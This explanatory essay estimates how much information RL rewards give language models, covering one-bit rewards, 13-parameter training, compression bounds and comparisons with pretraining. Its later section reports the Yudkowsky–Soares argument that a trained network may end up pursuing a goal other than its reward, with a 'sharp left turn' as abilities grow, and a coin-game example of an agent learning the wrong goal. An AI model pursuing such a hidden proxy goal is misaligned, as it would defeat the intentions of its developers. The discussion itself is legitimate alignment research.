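The remaining measure counts the information a network receives during training. It is easiest to calculate for methods such as GRPO, in which each answer's update is a direction in parameter space multiplied by a single number based on the reward. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines) points out that the direction does not depend on the reward function. Only the number therefore carries information about the reward function, and it carries at most one bit if it can take only two values.

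At one bit per answer, a run on about 10,000 math problems with 32 answers each could supply at most 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million answers, which could supply at most 5.3 million bits. The true figures are lower. If only 1% of answers are right, each reward carries 0.08 bits on average, and if none are right, the rewards carry no information. Other kinds of reinforcement learning might provide more, for example by training the model to predict what it will observe.

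For supervised learning, Thinking Machines puts the usual loss at around 1 bit per token, so a text of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 bits. This is the number of bits needed to memorize the text, and much of that information may be useless for anything else.

If rewards supply so little information, a small number of parameters should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the smallest version of LoRA has 3 million trainable parameters. Training only those taught the model math from rewards as well as training all its weights did.

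### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. It uses fixed random matrices to spread the effect of a few trainable numbers across a whole network. Training 13 such numbers, 208 bits in all, on 7,500 grade-school math problems brought the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy when it learned from rewards and 83% when it learned from worked solutions. With 120 numbers, it reached 95% and 84%.

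The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives the model's original accuracy as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table. The result is clearer in a separate run on harder problems, where training 13 parameters raised the average score across six math benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

The grade-school run generated four answers per problem in each of three passes, 90,000 in total. Their rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the trained parameters could store only 208. Given the original model and the fixed matrices, those 208 bits specify everything the model gained from training.

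Other models respond much less. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of at most 1.9 points from training up to four parameters in the basic 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models. The corresponding Qwen2.5 model gained 6.9 points on one benchmark with four trained parameters and 28.5 points with 81 million trained through LoRA. Morris and Mireshghallah's team suggest that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, training so few parameters mostly brings out an ability the model already had.

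With so few parameters, there was also little need for a gradient. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which uses only scores. With up to four parameters, Bayesian optimization matched or beat GRPO while using about 30% of the operations, but it fell behind with 64 and 256. This would be expected if the disadvantage of searching without gradients grows with the number of directions to search.

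A short update has another use, which is to show that a model hasn't merely memorized its training problems. Suppose an update takes C bits to describe and does well on m problems. Leaving out small terms, its accuracy on new problems of the same kind is very unlikely to be lower by more than

√(C ln 2 / 2m).

For 5,000 bits and 456,000 problems, the formula gives about 6 percentage points. For 20 million bits it gives more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained useful guarantees this way for a 4-billion-parameter model. They first trained a large LoRA update, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny update kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy and was about 15,000 times as compressible. The formula counts only the length of the final description, so the much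 larger search that came before it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### Twenty-nine gigabits and one megabit

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 gigabits. If the model then learns from a million pass-or-fail answers through reinforcement learning, the rewards supply at most one megabit, or about one part in 29,000 of that capacity. This ratio alone does not establish that reinforcement learning accounts for so small a share of what the model is.

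The division is meaningless, because 28.8 gigabits is the capacity for arbitrary data, while one megabit is a limit on the information received about which answers earn a reward. Neither figure is the amount of useful information in the model.

A better comparison for the million rewards is the feedback from pretraining. Morris and Sitawarin's team mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 1 bit per token, that is 15 terabits, or 15 million times what the rewards supply. It is also about 500 times the model's storage capacity, so the model can't have stored most of the text word for word.

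Even the ratio of two signals does not give the ratio of the improvements they produce. Suppose a network answers every yes-or-no question wrongly. One bit of feedback is enough to reverse its answers and raise its accuracy from 0% to 100%, because the network already contained everything else it needed to answer correctly.

Chernowitz (2026), in *Leveraged Learning*, calls this effect leverage and defines it as the expected gain in predictive ability divided by the expected information received. If a learner knows that two questions have opposite answers but not which is which, hearing one answer settles both. It has received one bit and removed two bits of uncertainty, so its leverage is 2. A learner with no prior knowledge has an expected leverage of 1. Pretraining gives a model much prior knowledge, so a reward may settle far more than the question it was given for.

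The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a complementary explanation, which it labels speculative. Rewards concern exactly the task that matters, whereas most pretraining feedback concerns words that have no bearing on it. As support, the post says that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. But the post also says that rewards carry far too few bits to teach a model language from scratch. Reinforcement learning works when the model is already close to what the task requires and succeeds at least occasionally.

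### Whether training resembles evolution

These measurements are relevant to a long-running argument about what we can learn about AI from evolution. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another researcher on AI risk, point out that natural selection favored genes for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception and care about many other things. Gradient descent likewise favors networks that score well. They argue that a network trained hard for a target may therefore end up pursuing something else, and that the difference may appear only once the network is capable enough to have new options.

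Critics, including Byrnes in his answer to CuriousApe11's question, reply that gradient descent, which writes a network's weights directly, is closer to learning within a lifetime. On this view, the genome corresponds to the training program, including its reward function, and what a person has learned by adulthood corresponds to the trained weights. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Pinker's view of lifetime learning, and that this explains some of their disagreements with others.

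Pope goes further and sees no reason to expect AI to make the kind of leap that took people from stone tools to spacecraft with little genetic change. That leap looks like a precedent for the "sharp left turn" Soares has predicted, a stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behavior does not. But Pope attributes the human leap to people passing on knowledge through culture, and AI training already accumulates what it learns in the weights from one step to the next.

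However, Charlie Steiner, answering the same question as Byrnes, notes that future systems may do much of their learning after training, in which case evolution could be the better comparison. Byrnes also still accepts part of the original argument, that training a system with a reward doesn't guarantee it will adopt that reward as its goal, or even know what the reward is. Evolution is a fair example of this, but Byrnes says the point can be made without it.

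The storage figures support one step in the critics' argument. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters and can hold at most 6.2 gigabits, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Genes can't specify those connections one by one, so development and learning must determine most of the detail.

Genes could still have a large influence over what people want. In the 13-parameter experiment, a couple of hundred bits noticeably changed the behavior of a network with billions of parameters. A genome could similarly use a small part of its capacity to specify what feels rewarding and leave the rest to learning. How much it does this is a question for neuroscience, because the number of bits is compatible with either school.

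Judging by the signal figures, the best comparison may change during training. Pretraining gets feedback on every token, somewhat as a brain continually checks its expectations against what it sees and hears. Reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end is closer to natural selection, because both reduce a long series of actions to one result. It still differs from natural selection in that each update directly changes the weights that produced the behavior.

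None of the four measures shows which goal a network has acquired. Suppose a network is trained on a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A network that seeks coins and one that runs to the right would earn the same rewards in every episode. A million episodes could supply up to a million bits about how to get past the obstacles, but none about which of the two goals the network has. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives a similar warning about its measure of the information a model absorbs, which covers how well the model predicts but not how it represents what it has learned.

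Moving the coin to the left would distinguish the two networks, because the one that runs to the right would fail. A single such episode would provide the bit of information that a million episodes with the coin in its usual place could not.
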